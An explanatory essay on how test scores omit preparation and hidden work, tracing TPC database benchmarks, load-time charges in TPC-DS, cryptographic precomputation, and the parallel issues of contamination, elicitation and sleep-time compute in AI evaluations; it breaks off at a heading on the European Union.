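# Accounting for precomputation, setup and hidden work in AI evaluations

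## What a test score counts and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing computer systems. *Relevance and Evolution of Benchmarking in Computer Systems* (Zablah, Sosa-Díaz and Garcia-Loureiro, 2025) describes it as a program, or a suite of programs, that represents a meaningful workload. Makers of databases and processors have used benchmark scores to sell their products since the 1980s, and AI companies now do the same with models. In both industries, much of the work behind a score can happen outside the measured part of the test. Accounting for that work means finding it, then deciding whether it belongs in the score, the stated cost or the description of what the testers did.

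In the mid-1980s, competing database vendors sold transaction processing systems, which record bank withdrawals and shop sales as they happen, and advertised their speed with a test called TP1. The test, which began inside IBM, imitated the work behind cash machines and gave a result in transactions per second. But it delivered the transactions in a batch, with no network to carry them and no users pausing to think between keystrokes. According to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), these omissions let vendors report inflated rates. Nobody supervised the test either, and the press and customers came to put little trust in the results.

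On April 1, 1985, the trade magazine Datamation printed a proposal for a better way to measure transaction processing. Its 24 authors signed as "Anon et al.", though Jim Gray of the computer maker Tandem did most of the writing. Gray (1999), in *Benchmarking Database Systems A Systematic Approach*, recalled that the pseudonym saved them from having to get the lawyers of five companies to agree. The longer version, Anon (1985), *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power*, traces its main test, DebitCredit, to a real purchase. In 1973 a large bank wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online, with a peak load of 100 transactions per second. One vendor bid $5 million and another $25 million.

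DebitCredit turned that bank's needs into a test. A message arrives from a teller's terminal. The system updates the customer's account, adds a line to a history file, updates the records of the teller and the branch, and sends a reply. Ninety-five percent of transactions must get a response within one second. The database has to grow with the claimed speed, so that a vendor claiming 10 transactions per second loads a tenth of the bank's data and a vendor claiming 1,000 loads ten times as much. DeWitt and Levine (2008), in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, explain that Gray wanted to stop vendors from shrinking the data until it fitted in memory. Beside the speed the authors wanted a price, covering five years of hardware, software and maintenance. (People used the names loosely at the time. The article gives TP1 as another name for the same transaction, while Shanley keeps it for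 the version without terminals.)

The DebitCredit test left out several things, as its authors acknowledged. It did not measure how long a system takes to restart after a crash. Its price covered only the machine room, typically a tenth of the cost of the whole system once terminals and communication lines were included, and the authors found no reasonable way to capture the "other 90%". It also excluded the labor of getting the test to run. The authors had set up DebitCredit from scratch in a week, but they estimated that the "leanest-meanest" system, the fastest in their table at 400 transactions per second, would need six months of expert time. The test also left out the cost of outages. By the authors' estimate, which they admitted was controversial, a system with 10,000 users that failed for half an hour each week would cost $100,000 in lost labor over five years for each transaction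 per second of capacity, compared with $40,000 for the leanest system itself.

The figures in the table came from vendors testing their own products. Anon reports that customers typically paid three to five times as much per unit of speed and reached a small fraction of the advertised rates. Anon suspects that vendors tuned their systems perfectly for the test, while customers were busy getting theirs to work at all.

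Even after DebitCredit was published as a better test, vendors began dropping the requirements that slowed them down. In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first benchmark, TPC-A, followed in November 1989 and was DebitCredit with some rules loosened and others tightened. Only 90 percent of transactions now had to meet the time limit, which rose from one second to two, but the price had to include the terminals, and added tests checked that the database handled its transactions reliably. Each result had to come with a public full disclosure report, and the council later added certified auditors. Processor makers had a similar quarrel over small artificial test programs, and in 1988 a group of workstation vendors founded what is now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). SPEC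 supplies source code based on real applications, which testers compile and tune for their own machines. *Emerging trends* (Church and Alonso, 2024) repeats an account by John Mashey, who helped create SPEC, in which engineers from rival firms compared notes in a Silicon Valley bar and found that they were all running much the same programs with slightly different inputs.

### The measured interval and the system under test

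Two terms from this history also apply to AI. The measured interval is the part of a test whose time, cost or output counts toward the score. In DebitCredit, the response clock started when the last bit of a message arrived from the communication line and stopped when the first bit of the reply went out. The messages were part of the workload, but a slow line did not increase the measured response time.

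The system under test is everything whose performance the score represents, and people can disagree in good faith about what it includes. In 1990, after a long internal argument, the TPC published a second benchmark, TPC-B, which used the same banking transaction as TPC-A but left out the network and terminals. Companies that sold servers or database software said this was closer to what their customers bought. According to Shanley, opponents answered that the lighter load would raise the rates and that leaving terminals out of the price would make the cost figures look better too. A TPC-B rate is a fair measure of a database server, but it would have badly misled a bank that read it as the speed of a complete teller network.

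Hidden work is work that contributed to a result but is missing from its score, stated cost or description. Work can fall outside the measured interval without being hidden. Six months of expert setup is hidden from a reader who sees only "400 transactions per second". If the vendor states the setup time and its cost, the reader can decide how much they matter.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

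A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that software uses to produce text in response to other text. The software first splits the input into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of writing, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after errors to make better predictions more likely. After this stage, the model can continue a text but is not yet very good at following instructions.

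Developers therefore train the model further in a second stage, called post-training. They use examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's replies, and practice tasks such as math problems whose solutions a computer can check. They can also use this stage to tailor the model to a particular kind of work or test.

For many uses, the finished model then goes into a scaffold, software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. A scaffold for programming might let the model open files, run the code it writes and try again when the code fails. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and every token takes computation. The total is its inference compute, as distinct from the computation used in training. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before answering, so the same weights can score higher when the tester allows more tokens.

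The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more initial training. Readers can therefore infer less from a model's name on a results table than they once could, because the score belongs to the model together with its scaffold, settings and token allowance. Evaluators often mark only the final answer, as right or wrong.

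AI has nothing as settled as the TPC's rulebook for recording all this. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on its draft guidance early in 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### When the hidden work happens

The simplest way to sort hidden work is by when somebody does it.

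Much of the work behind a test score happens before the test. A developer might train a model on thousands of problems written in the style of a well-known math exam, so that much of the work needed to solve the exam is done during training. If the training data includes the exam's own questions or answers, the problem is called contamination. *Best Practice* (2026) warns that training on a benchmark's format alone may also raise a score above what the system would achieve on unseen material. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union.

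A score can also leave out work done during the test. Suppose a scaffold asks the model each question fifty times and submits the most common answer. The results table lists one model and one score, so a buyer can't tell from it that each answer took fifty runs.

Some of the work needed to complete a task happens after the test has been scored. Suppose a coding model changes a program, the change passes the automatic checks, and the benchmark counts the task as solved. The program's maintainer then spends an afternoon rewriting the change because it broke something the checks did not cover. The score leaves out this work, although it was needed to produce a working program, which is what "solved" suggests to most readers.

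The last kind is the work spent on unreported attempts. Suppose a team tries thirty prompts and publishes only the best result. The other twenty-nine cost money, and trying them also raises the published figure, because the best of thirty noisy results is partly luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not object to such refinement where the purpose calls for it, but asks evaluators to document each iteration, including what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

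These kinds overlap somewhat. For example, making thirty attempts to find a prompt is also preparation done before the final run. Sorting them is still useful because they need different remedies. Keeping the test questions secret can deal with contamination, but it does nothing about the afternoon of repairs.

### Three questions a score may answer

Whether any of this work should count depends on what the reader wants to know. The Network's guidance begins by advising that the purpose of an evaluation "shapes every decision that follows". Three purposes account for most of the disagreement about what to count.

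A buyer wants to know what they will get for their money. Church and Alonso attribute SPEC's influence to the fact that it answered the question of which computer to buy, and they note that when SPEC first offered two numbers, customers insisted on one. Preparation that comes with the product is part of what the buyer gets, while any the buyer has to do is an extra cost. A useful test for buyers copies the conditions of ordinary use as closely as possible, including the style of the prompts.

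Some readers of a test score want to know how well a system handles problems that nobody prepared it for. To measure this, test designers keep the test material from developers. Defense One (2026) reported in July on a voluntary NIST program, the AI Technology Evaluation, that tests models on blind data, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. How a system handles unforeseen problems also matters to buyers of general-purpose systems, who seldom know what they will need next year. Church and Alonso compare language models to programmable processors because the makers of both sell performance on unknown programs, with unknown inputs, for unknown users.

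Safety testers want to know the most a system could do. A low score gives little reassurance that a model couldn't help attack a power grid if a better prompt would have raised that score. Testers therefore try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. The Network's guidance warns of errors in both directions. With too little elicitation, testers miss abilities the model has. They can also tune so closely to the test items that the result overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

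An invented example shows how each question applies to one piece of preparation. A security company wants to sell a language model that finds flaws in the software behind online shops. Its engineers spend six weeks building a scaffold, which includes tools that let the model run a shop's code and see what breaks, and a catalog of programming mistakes common in such software. For the test, an outside tester plants 200 flaws in a set of shop programs that are new to both the engineers and the model. The model finds 70 of the flaws on its own and 140 with the scaffold.

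For a shop owner, 140 is the right figure if the scaffold comes with the product and the owner's software resembles the programs in the test. The purchase price then covers the six weeks of engineering that went into the scaffold. If the company sells the bare model and customers have to build their own scaffolds, the figure leaves out six weeks of engineering that each customer will have to pay for.

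A researcher who wants to know whether the model can find flaws in unfamiliar kinds of software should not use the 140. Nobody has written a catalog for the code of a hospital scanner, for example, so the system might do hardly better on it than the bare model did on the shops. For a safety tester, the 70 would be misleading, because criminals can spend six weeks on preparation too. The tester may also want to see what six months would do.

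If the engineers had copied the 200 planted flaws into the catalog, the system could have found every one. That score would be no use to the shop owner, the researcher or the safety tester, because no other program contains those 200 flaws.

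## Precomputed answers in database benchmarks

Precomputation is work done before a question arrives so that answering it takes less work. Companies run the same queries on their sales records week after week, so database makers have good reason to offer it. In the late 1990s, precomputation made one of the TPC's benchmarks useless for its original purpose. The council first tried banning it in one test and allowing it in another. The designers of the next benchmark decided to count it against a system's score.

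### How a stored summary works

A query is a question that a user puts to a database. Suppose a furniture chain with two stores keeps this table of its sales:

| Sale | Month | Store | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | North | Lamp | $40 |
| 2 | March | South | Chair | $90 |
| 3 | March | North | Chair | $90 |
| 4 | April | North | Lamp | $40 |
| 5 | April | South | Lamp | $40 |
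| 6 | April | South | Chair | $90 |

To total the North store's sales for March, the database reads all six rows, keeps the two that match and adds their amounts to get $130. This is instant with six rows but could take hours with 600 million.

The database can do the adding in advance. A materialized view is the result of a query that the database keeps on disk, like any other table. One that totals the sales by month and store looks like this:

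| Month | Store | Total |
|---|---|---|
| March | North | $130 |
| March | South | $90 |
| April | North | $40 |
| April | South | $130 |

Now the database reads one row instead of six. If the chain had made 600 million sales in those two months, the view would still have only four rows, and the answer would come back almost at once. Users still ask about the sales table as before, and the optimizer, the part of the software that plans each query, uses the view where it can.

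Before anyone asks a question, though, the database has to read every sale once to build the view. Each new sale then requires two changes. If North sells a chair in April, the database adds a row to the sales table and raises a total in the view from $40 to $130. And the view helps only with questions that somebody foresaw. The database can get the total for March by adding two of the view's rows, but the view does not list items, so to get the revenue from chairs the database has to go back to the 600 million sales.

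### How summaries broke TPC-D

The TPC approved TPC-D in April 1995. Unlike the council's earlier benchmarks, it tested decision support, in which managers search accumulated records to see how the business is doing. Its 17 queries ran on databases of up to 3 terabytes. One calculated how much more revenue a company would have earned without certain discounts.

The TPC-D specification (TPC, 1998) called the benchmark's queries ad hoc, meaning that users make them up as they go along and the database's administrator can't prepare for them. But the specification also printed the queries, so anyone running TPC-D knew exactly which summaries to build, unlike an administrator facing real ad hoc questions.

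This mattered little until database makers began to sell materialized views. ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999) credits IBM with developing them and reports that Oracle had since added them to its database. Microsoft planned to add them to the next version of SQL Server. "What used to take hours now takes seconds," said Barry Goffe, a Microsoft product manager.

At the Comdex trade fair in November 1998, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, offered $1 million to anyone who could get SQL Server to run one TPC-D query even a hundredth as fast as Oracle's database. ESJ's *A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (1999) reported that the challenge was to run query 5 on a terabyte of data. This query adds up the revenue from sales in which the customer and the supplier are in the same country. ITPro Today's *Microsoft meets Oracle $1 million challenge* (1999) gave Oracle's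 time as 71.5 seconds, so a challenger had just under two hours. Otey (1999), in *All's Fair?*, complained that Oracle had unfairly chosen a test that suited its materialized views. In March 1999, Microsoft (1999) announced that it and Hewlett-Packard had matched Oracle's performance on the same business problem for less than a sixteenth of the cost.

The TPC's scoring method magnified the effect of summaries. TPC-D's score for a single user rested on the geometric mean of the query times, which multiplies the times and takes a root instead of adding them and dividing. Poess and Floyd, in *New TPC Benchmarks for Decision Support and Web Commerce*, give the example of three queries that take 10, 12 and 500 seconds. Their ordinary average is 174 seconds and their geometric mean is about 39. If a summary cuts the 10-second query to a tenth of a second, the ordinary average falls only to 171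 seconds, but the geometric mean falls to 8.4. The system's score becomes more than four times as high, although a user who runs all three queries saves only about 10 seconds out of almost nine minutes.

In November 1998 the council still planned to keep TPC-D as a single benchmark. Shanley (1998), in the council's newsletter, *TPC Benchmark Status*, described plans for a second version with 22 queries and a third with more kinds of data. In the March 1999 issue, Shanley reported that the times for several queries had "plunged nearly to zero". Much of the work had moved from running the queries to loading the database, when the system builds its summaries. TPC-D let vendors build any number of summaries without a penalty in the score.

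Vendors who used materialized views in TPC-D were not cheating. The rules already banned benchmark specials, which are features that improve a result without a matching benefit in real use, but materialized views did benefit customers who knew their questions in advance. According to Shanley, everyone who discussed the matter at the council agreed on that, and also that TPC-D had helped bring the technology about. Shanley argued that the results were still comparable because any vendor could use the technique under the same rules. This is a reasonable defense of the contest between vendors, but the scores no longer showed how long new questions would take, so they would not have helped a buyer whose analysts came up with new questions every day.

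The companies that objected had interests of their own. ESJ's *Hardware OEMs Release TPC Benchmarks Based on Shiloh* (1999) lists Microsoft among those who complained that, because of materialized views, TPC-D was no longer useful for measuring ad hoc queries. The version of SQL Server that Microsoft was selling at the time did not have materialized views.

### One benchmark becomes two

In February 1999 the council decided that TPC-D represented two different situations. In one, a company runs much the same reports repeatedly, so its administrator can prepare for them. In the other, nobody knows the next question in advance. The members voted by the required two-thirds majority to replace TPC-D with a benchmark for each, and both took effect that April. TPC-R, for reporting, allowed summaries that contained the answers to its queries, while TPC-H, for ad hoc questions, did not.

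The two benchmarks used the same data, the same 22 queries and the same scoring method, but differed in what the tester could build beforehand. In TPC-R, a tester could have used the furniture chain's view of monthly totals. In TPC-H, the tester could have an index on the sale dates. Like the index of a book, it helps the database find the rows for March, but the database still has to add them up. The current TPC-H rules (TPC, 2022) limit each such structure to a single table and to a date or one of the identifying keys that link tables, which excludes sums of money.

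The 22 queries in TPC-H were no more secret than the 17 in TPC-D, but the council required testers to behave as if they did not know them. Testers may choose only settings that an administrator could reasonably choose from the product's documentation and a general idea of the workload, and those settings may not refer to particular queries. *The Making of TPC-DS*, by Nambiar and Poess, who worked on the next benchmark, calls TPC-H's restrictions artificial but very robust. It also admits that engineers who know the queries can still tune the database software itself to run them well, even without building forbidden structures.

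In the May 1999 issue of the newsletter, Shanley reported that several decision support specialists had remarked that real companies do not divide neatly into the two kinds of buyer for whom the split seemed to provide suitable results. A company's staff start with standard reports, and the answers lead them to ask new questions for which nobody has built a summary. Such a company needs a system that handles both the standard reports and the new questions well.

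By September 2000, vendors had published 16 results for TPC-H and two for TPC-R, according to Poess and Floyd. Nambiar and Poess write that TPC-R never attracted notable attention and that the TPC withdrew it in January 2006, although the TPC's website gives the date as January 1, 2005. The Register's *New standard test of Big Data bang per system buck rolls out* (2012) says that both vendors and users came to shun it as useless. One likely reason is a problem that Nambiar and Poess describe in TPC-D. When precomputing summaries doesn't count against a score, the score no longer rises in proportion to the hardware, and companies that sell hardware lose interest in publishing it.

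### Charging for the load

TPC-H required testers to measure and publish how long the database took to load, but load time did not count toward the main score. As a result, Nambiar and Poess observe, "little consideration is given to it when running the benchmark".

The next benchmark, TPC-DS, brought both kinds of question back into one test. Its data describe a retailer that sells through stores, a catalog and the web. In the 2006 draft, testers could build elaborate summaries for the catalog sales, which made up a quarter of the data, but only basic structures for the rest. So that these summaries would not be free, the designers put part of the load time into the score:

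**Score = SF × 3600 × 198 × S / (TQR1 + TDM + TQR2 + 0.01 × S × TLoad)**

The numerator counts queries. S is the number of streams, each representing one user who submits all 99 of the benchmark's queries to the database, one after another. The streams run at the same time, and the whole process is run twice, so the system answers 198 queries per stream. The factor 3600 converts queries per second into queries per hour.

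SF is the scale factor, the size of the raw data in gigabytes. A system that answers 100 queries an hour on 100 gigabytes might answer only 10 an hour on 1,000 gigabytes. Without SF, its score would fall by the same proportion, which Nambiar and Poess say marketing teams would not like. Multiplying by SF gives a score of 10,000 in both cases.

The denominator is a sum of times in seconds. TQR1 and TQR2 are the times for the two query runs. TDM is the time for the data maintenance run between them, in which the system takes in new data and updates its summaries. The second query run stops testers from postponing those updates until after the test. TLoad is the time spent loading the database, and the formula adds 1 percent of it for each stream.

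An invented example shows the effect of the charge. Two systems run the test on 1,000 gigabytes with seven streams, the draft's minimum for that size, so each answers 1,386 queries. One system has no summaries, while the other has many, which speed up its queries but slow its loading and maintenance.

| | Plain system | System with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| First query run | 4 hours | 3 hours |
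| Data maintenance | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Second query run | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Load | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Queries per hour, ignoring load | 154 | 173 |
| Load time charged (7 percent) | 0.7 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Queries per hour, charging for load | 143 | 137 |

If the load isn't counted, the system with summaries wins, finishing 1,386 queries in 8 hours while the plain system takes 9. When the load is counted, the totals rise to 10.1 hours for the system with summaries and 9.7 for the plain system, so the plain system wins. The published scores would be a thousand times the number of queries per hour, because of the scale factor.

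The load charge is multiplied by the number of streams, S, because testers can choose any number of streams, subject to a minimum. Suppose the charge were instead a fixed 7 percent of load time, and both testers doubled their streams to 14. If the queries and the maintenance then took twice as long, the load charge would be spread over twice as many queries, and the system with summaries would again score higher, at 153 queries an hour against 148. Multiplying the charge by S prevents this, because each query then carries 1/19,800 of the load time however many streams a tester runs. That is about 1.8 seconds for the plain system and 5.5 for the one with summaries.

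No property of databases makes 1 percent the right weight. In the example, any weight below about 0.7 percent would put the system with summaries first. Nambiar and Poess concede that the fraction might sound arbitrary, but they argue that a benchmark metric should allow impartial comparisons and need not perfectly simulate a particular company's system.

### The current formula

The council had hoped to have TPC-DS in use in 2006, but according to The Register the benchmark did not come out until 2012. The scoring has changed since the draft. In version 4.0.0 of the specification, TPC (2024) defines the score as follows, with times in hours and the result rounded down to a whole number:

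**Score = SF × Q / ⁴√(TPT × TTT × TDM × TLD)**

Q is again the number of queries, 99 for each stream. TPT is the time a single user takes to run all the queries in a new test, multiplied by the number of streams. TTT is the combined time of two tests with many users at once, and TDM is the combined time of two rounds of data maintenance. TLD accounts for loading and is still 0.01 times the number of streams times the load time.

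The load charge looks the same as before, but the denominator is now the geometric mean of four times instead of a sum. Changing the weight from 1 percent to 2 percent would therefore lower every score in the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Load time affects the ranking only through the ratio between one system's load time and another's. A system that takes three times as long to load as another scores 24 percent lower, other things being equal, whether its load takes three minutes or three days.

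This is much harsher on the system with summaries in the example. It cuts query times by a quarter but doubles the maintenance and triples the load. Under the 2006 formula it finished 4 percent behind the plain system. With the same proportions under the current formula, and assuming that the single-user test also speeds up by a quarter, it would finish about 26 percent behind. (The current rules require an even number of streams, so neither system could still run with seven.)

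Nambiar and Poess criticized the geometric means in the earlier benchmarks because cutting a query from six hours to two raised the score as much as cutting one from six seconds to two, although customers care far more about the hours. The current formula takes the mean over whole phases of the test rather than single queries, but the objection still applies to loading, since a vendor that cuts its load time from three minutes to one gains as much as a vendor that cuts it from three days to one.

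### What counts as load time

Counting load time against a system works only if testers can't do the same work untimed. The TPC therefore starts timing when the tester begins to create the tables or when the system reads the first character of data, whichever comes first. It stops when the data is loaded, every summary exists and the system has its test settings. The measured time includes building indexes and summaries, checking the data against any constraints, and gathering the statistics that the optimizer uses to plan queries. If the system needs a backup copy to protect the data against a failed disk, the time to make it counts too. When timing stops, the system must be able to start the test without further changes.

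The exemptions cover work that gives the system no advantage on these particular queries. A tester may create the test data in advance with the TPC's own program and copy the files to the machine, since a real company would already have its data. Disk formatting and any other setup not specific to TPC-DS are also exempt, as are optional backups and the checks that the auditor asks for.

Testers may not run the benchmark's queries, or similar ones, while the database is loading, because a system that had just answered them might still have the relevant data in memory when the test began.

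Even so, TPC-DS, like DebitCredit, leaves out the labor of preparation. An engineer might spend weeks working out which summaries would best serve the 99 queries, but only the time the system takes to build them counts toward the score.

### Why the last details of the queries come late

The published queries are templates with blanks for values such as a year, a month or a product category. A program fills in the blanks using a random number generator. In both TPC-H and TPC-DS, the generator's starting number, called a seed, comes from the time at which the database finished loading. In TPC-H, for example, a load that ended at 2:07:32 p.m. on March 9 would give the seed 0309140732, and the streams that follow would use that number plus one, plus two and so on.

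Anyone who has the seed can work out the exact queries, so the TPC ensures that the seed doesn't exist until the summaries are finished. In TPC-DS, the single-user test then follows immediately. The rules also forbid testers from delaying the end of the load in a way that would make its time, and therefore the seed, predictable.

Random values may make some queries easier than others, a problem AI evaluators also face when they write fresh questions for each test. A query about December, for example, has more sales to add up than one about February. TPC-DS therefore divides the year into three zones: January to July, August to October, and November to December. Within a zone, the data generator makes sales equally likely on every date. Each query that depends on the date always draws from the same zone, so a tester gains very little from a lucky seed.

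Late seeding prevents a tester from storing the answer to one exact query, but the tester can still prepare for every value that could fill the blank. If the template is for a store's takings in a given month, the furniture chain's four-row view contains the answer whichever store and month the seed determines. Where the rules allow such a view, the only penalty is the time needed to build it and keep it up to date.

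## How to charge for work done in advance

Like the designers of TPC-DS, AI evaluators must decide how much of the work done in advance to count, and AI systems often require much more of it.

Suppose a company sells a model that answers questions about tax. The model reasons at length, and each answer costs $2.10. The company then spends $1,000,000 on writing worked examples and training the model on them, after which an answer costs $0.10. An outside tester gives the prepared model 500 questions and wants to publish the cost per question. There are four simple rules for dealing with the million dollars:

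| Rule | Published cost per question |
|---|---|
| Ignore the preparation | $0.10 |
| Charge all of it to the test | $2,000.10 |
| Spread it over expected uses (here, 5 million questions) | $0.30 |
| Report it separately | $0.10, plus a statement that preparation cost $1,000,000 |

Spreading the cost means taking an average. If P is the cost of preparation, n is the number of questions the prepared system will answer, and q is the cost of answering one of them, then:

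**Cost per question = P/n + q**

Each answer is now $2 cheaper, so the company recovers its million dollars after 500,000 questions. If customers ask only 50,000, the average cost per answer is $20.10, and the company would have spent less by leaving the model unchanged. If they ask 50 million, the average is $0.12, of which the preparation accounts for $0.02.

Charging the full cost of preparation to the test means setting n to 500, which adds $2,000 to the cost of each question. This is fair if the preparation is useless outside the test, but makes no sense for a product with millions of users. Ignoring the cost of preparation is equivalent to setting n to infinity.

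Spreading the cost of preparation over n questions requires a forecast of n, and a seller has good reason to guess high. The right n also depends on who pays. An accounting firm that prepared its own model and asked it 3,000 questions a year would spend $333 a question on preparation in the first year. When the tax law changes, the company has to write new examples, so n should include only the questions asked before the change. A benchmark's rules could fix n for everyone, much as DebitCredit's rules fixed five years as the period for its price.

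Reporting advance work separately avoids the need to forecast n, because readers can put their own value into the formula. But people compare systems by the main number, so testers may neglect advance work that doesn't affect it, as they did with load times in TPC-H.

### Codebreaking with free preparation

Cryptographers have long had to decide whether preparation counts, because an attacker can spend years getting ready before intercepting a message.

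A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a number an attacker wants to find. Trying all N possible keys takes up to N steps for every message. Or the attacker can encrypt one common phrase under every key in advance and store the results in a sorted table. Finding a key then takes about one step, but the table has N entries. Hellman (1980) described a method between these extremes in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*.

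The attacker picks a random key, encrypts the common phrase with it, turns the result into another key and repeats the process many times. This produces a long chain of keys, but the attacker stores only the first and last. Later, the attacker intercepts the phrase encrypted under a secret key and repeats the same process from that result until it produces a stored last key. The attacker then regenerates that chain from its first key. The secret key is usually the one just before the intercepted result.

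Chains sometimes merge, and the more chains a table holds, the more work is wasted this way. The attacker therefore builds many tables, each with a slightly different rule for turning a result into a key. Hellman chose N^(1/3) tables, each with N^(1/3) chains of N^(1/3) steps. Building them takes about N steps, as many as trying every key once. After that, each secret key takes about N^(2/3) steps to find, and the tables use N^(2/3) units of memory.

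If N is 2^60, or about a billion billion, the preparation takes about 2^60 steps. Finding each key then takes about 2^40 steps, or roughly a trillion, and about 2^40 words of memory. Trying every key would take about a million times as many steps. The method occasionally fails because some keys are not in any of the tables.

Hellman's formula leaves out the N steps of preparation because the attacker can do them at leisure. But Hellman added that in practice the preparation must not be excessive, and calculated how long it would take for the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's cipher at the time, which had 2^56 keys. A single encryption unit would need 11,000 years to prepare. A $4 million machine with 10,000 units could prepare in about 1.1 years and then find 100 keys a day. If it ran at full capacity for another five years, each key found would cost about $25, compared with an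 estimated $5,000 if each were found by trying every possible key.

Hellman recognized that the $25 figure depends on n, because the attacker needs enough messages to keep the machine busy. He estimated that the machine cost about $2,500 a day, so an attacker with only one key to find each day would pay about $2,500 per key.

Tables of this kind later worked well against stored passwords. Openwall, a computer security project, cites a 2003 refinement by Philippe Oechslin that used 1.4 gigabytes of tables to recover 99.9 percent of alphanumeric Windows passwords from their scrambled form in 13.6 seconds. The defense is to mix a large random value, called a salt, into each password before scrambling it. The attacker would then need separate tables for every salt, so the preparation is no longer shared among many passwords and n in the formula falls to about one.

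### Attacks that nobody could prepare

Hellman's preparation took a lot of work but was possible. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) shows what happens when a definition ignores the work of preparation.

Cryptographers commonly say a system has a security level of 2^128 if no attack with a high chance of success takes less time than that. This definition covers every attack program that could exist, including those nobody could ever write. In a talk, Bernstein and Lange illustrated the problem with a program that contains the first eight digits of pi. Given a position from one to eight, it finds the right digit in four steps. A similar program with a billion digits would need only about 31 steps, because the step count leaves out the work of calculating the digits.

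In 2000 a group of cryptographers tried to close this gap by adding a program's length to its running time, so that the size of an attack's table counted too. Bernstein and Lange showed that this was not enough. Their main example was P-256, a system that helps protect web connections. The best published attack takes about 2^128 operations. With the right table, an attacker could break a key in about 2^85, even counting the table's length. But building the table would take about 2^170 operations, about four trillion times as many as the best published attack.

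Bernstein and Lange expect that nobody will ever produce the attack program, so they stressed that users of P-256 have nothing to worry about. But the program exists mathematically, so by the standard definition P-256's security level is far below 2^128.

Spreading the work over many keys would not solve this problem. Building and using the table would take less total work than breaking each key separately once there were more than about four trillion keys, but no attacker would have the resources to build it, however many keys there were to break. An evaluator has to check whether anyone could do the precomputation P at all before dividing it by n.

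Applying the same discount to every system would not help either. Bernstein and Lange estimate that not counting preparation divides the exponent in the work an attack takes by 1.5 for elliptic curves, the family that includes P-256, but by only 1.16 for RSA, another widely used system. A ranking that ignores preparation can therefore put systems in the wrong order. Bernstein and Lange recommended two of the changes to the definition that they analyzed. One measures an attack by its hardware area multiplied by its running time, so that a large table counts for as long as the attack runs. The other considers whether anyone could construct the attack.

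Safety testers can make the same mistake when they ask what a model could do with the best possible prompt. For almost any task, some prompt would get the answer out of a model, because the prompt could contain the answer. The danger depends on whether an attacker could find a successful prompt with the time, money and knowledge that attackers have, not on whether one exists.

### Studying the material before the question

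A language model can prepare for questions much as a database does. People often ask about material that the system already has, such as a contract or a program's code. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave the model this material before the question and prompted it to draw inferences that might be useful later and rewrite the material to include them. The model then used the rewritten version to answer the question.

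For their main tests, the researchers split math problems into two parts. In one competition problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. Alice goes first. The model could study these rules before receiving the question, which was how many stack sizes up to 2,024 allow Bob to guarantee a win. A model might work out in advance that Bob can win whenever the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by five, and then only have to count those numbers once it received the question.

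With this preparation, models could reach the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. The gains were largest when the model had few tokens for its answer. When models had more tokens on grade-school problems, they did slightly better without the preparation, perhaps because the prepared notes contained distracting material. OpenAI's o1 gained little on the competition problems. In a programming test that scored models on which files they changed, preparation reduced token use by a factor of at most about 1.5, and models with a large token limit again did better without it.

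A benchmark that counts only the tokens used after the question arrives would show the fivefold saving but omit the tokens spent beforehand. Lin and colleagues also calculated a cost that included both. When ten questions shared the same material, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. The preparation was less worthwhile when fewer questions shared the material.

That figure depends on a choice of price. The researchers counted a token produced while the user waits as ten times as expensive as one produced in advance, because fast service can cost roughly that much more. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model needs 1,000 tokens per question without preparation and 200 with it, and the preparation takes 20,000 tokens. The table gives the average cost per question for ten questions, in units of one token produced in advance:

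| | Without preparation | With preparation | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting tokens cost ten times as much | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3 |
| All tokens cost the same | 1,000 | 2,200 | 25 |

The tenfold price may be right for a company whose machines would otherwise sit idle at night. An evaluator measuring how much computation the method uses should count all tokens equally. In this example, including preparation would then more than double the total.

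As with database summaries, the benefit depends on foreseeing the question. Lin and colleagues used another language model, Llama 2, to estimate how predictable each question was from the material, and found that preparation helped more when questions were more predictable. They compare their method to precomputed database summaries, citing a 1997 paper by Jim Gray and others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the technique as a way for AI agents to organize their memory between a user's requests. Testing such an agent with an empty memory would leave out both the benefit of the preparation and the computation it required.

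### More training or longer answers

Developers can also shift work between training a model and running it. Lin and colleagues build on a 2024 paper by Charlie Snell and others, who found that using extra computation to answer a question can be more effective than making the model larger. But the extra computation recurs with every question, and Lin and colleagues note that a single query can take several minutes and cost tens of dollars.

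The same formula shows when each approach takes less total computation. Suppose two models get the same score. The larger one took 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and uses 10^15 to answer a question. The smaller one took 10^24 to train, but it reasons for longer and uses 10^16 per question. The larger model needed 9 × 10^24 more operations in training but uses 9 × 10^15 fewer on each question, so its total is lower after a billion questions.

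A billion questions is not many for a popular chatbot, but it may be more than anyone will ever ask a model that a hospital trains for its own use. Reporting only the computation used for answers makes the larger model look ten times as efficient as the smaller one, and reporting only the computation used for training does the reverse.

### What the European Union counts

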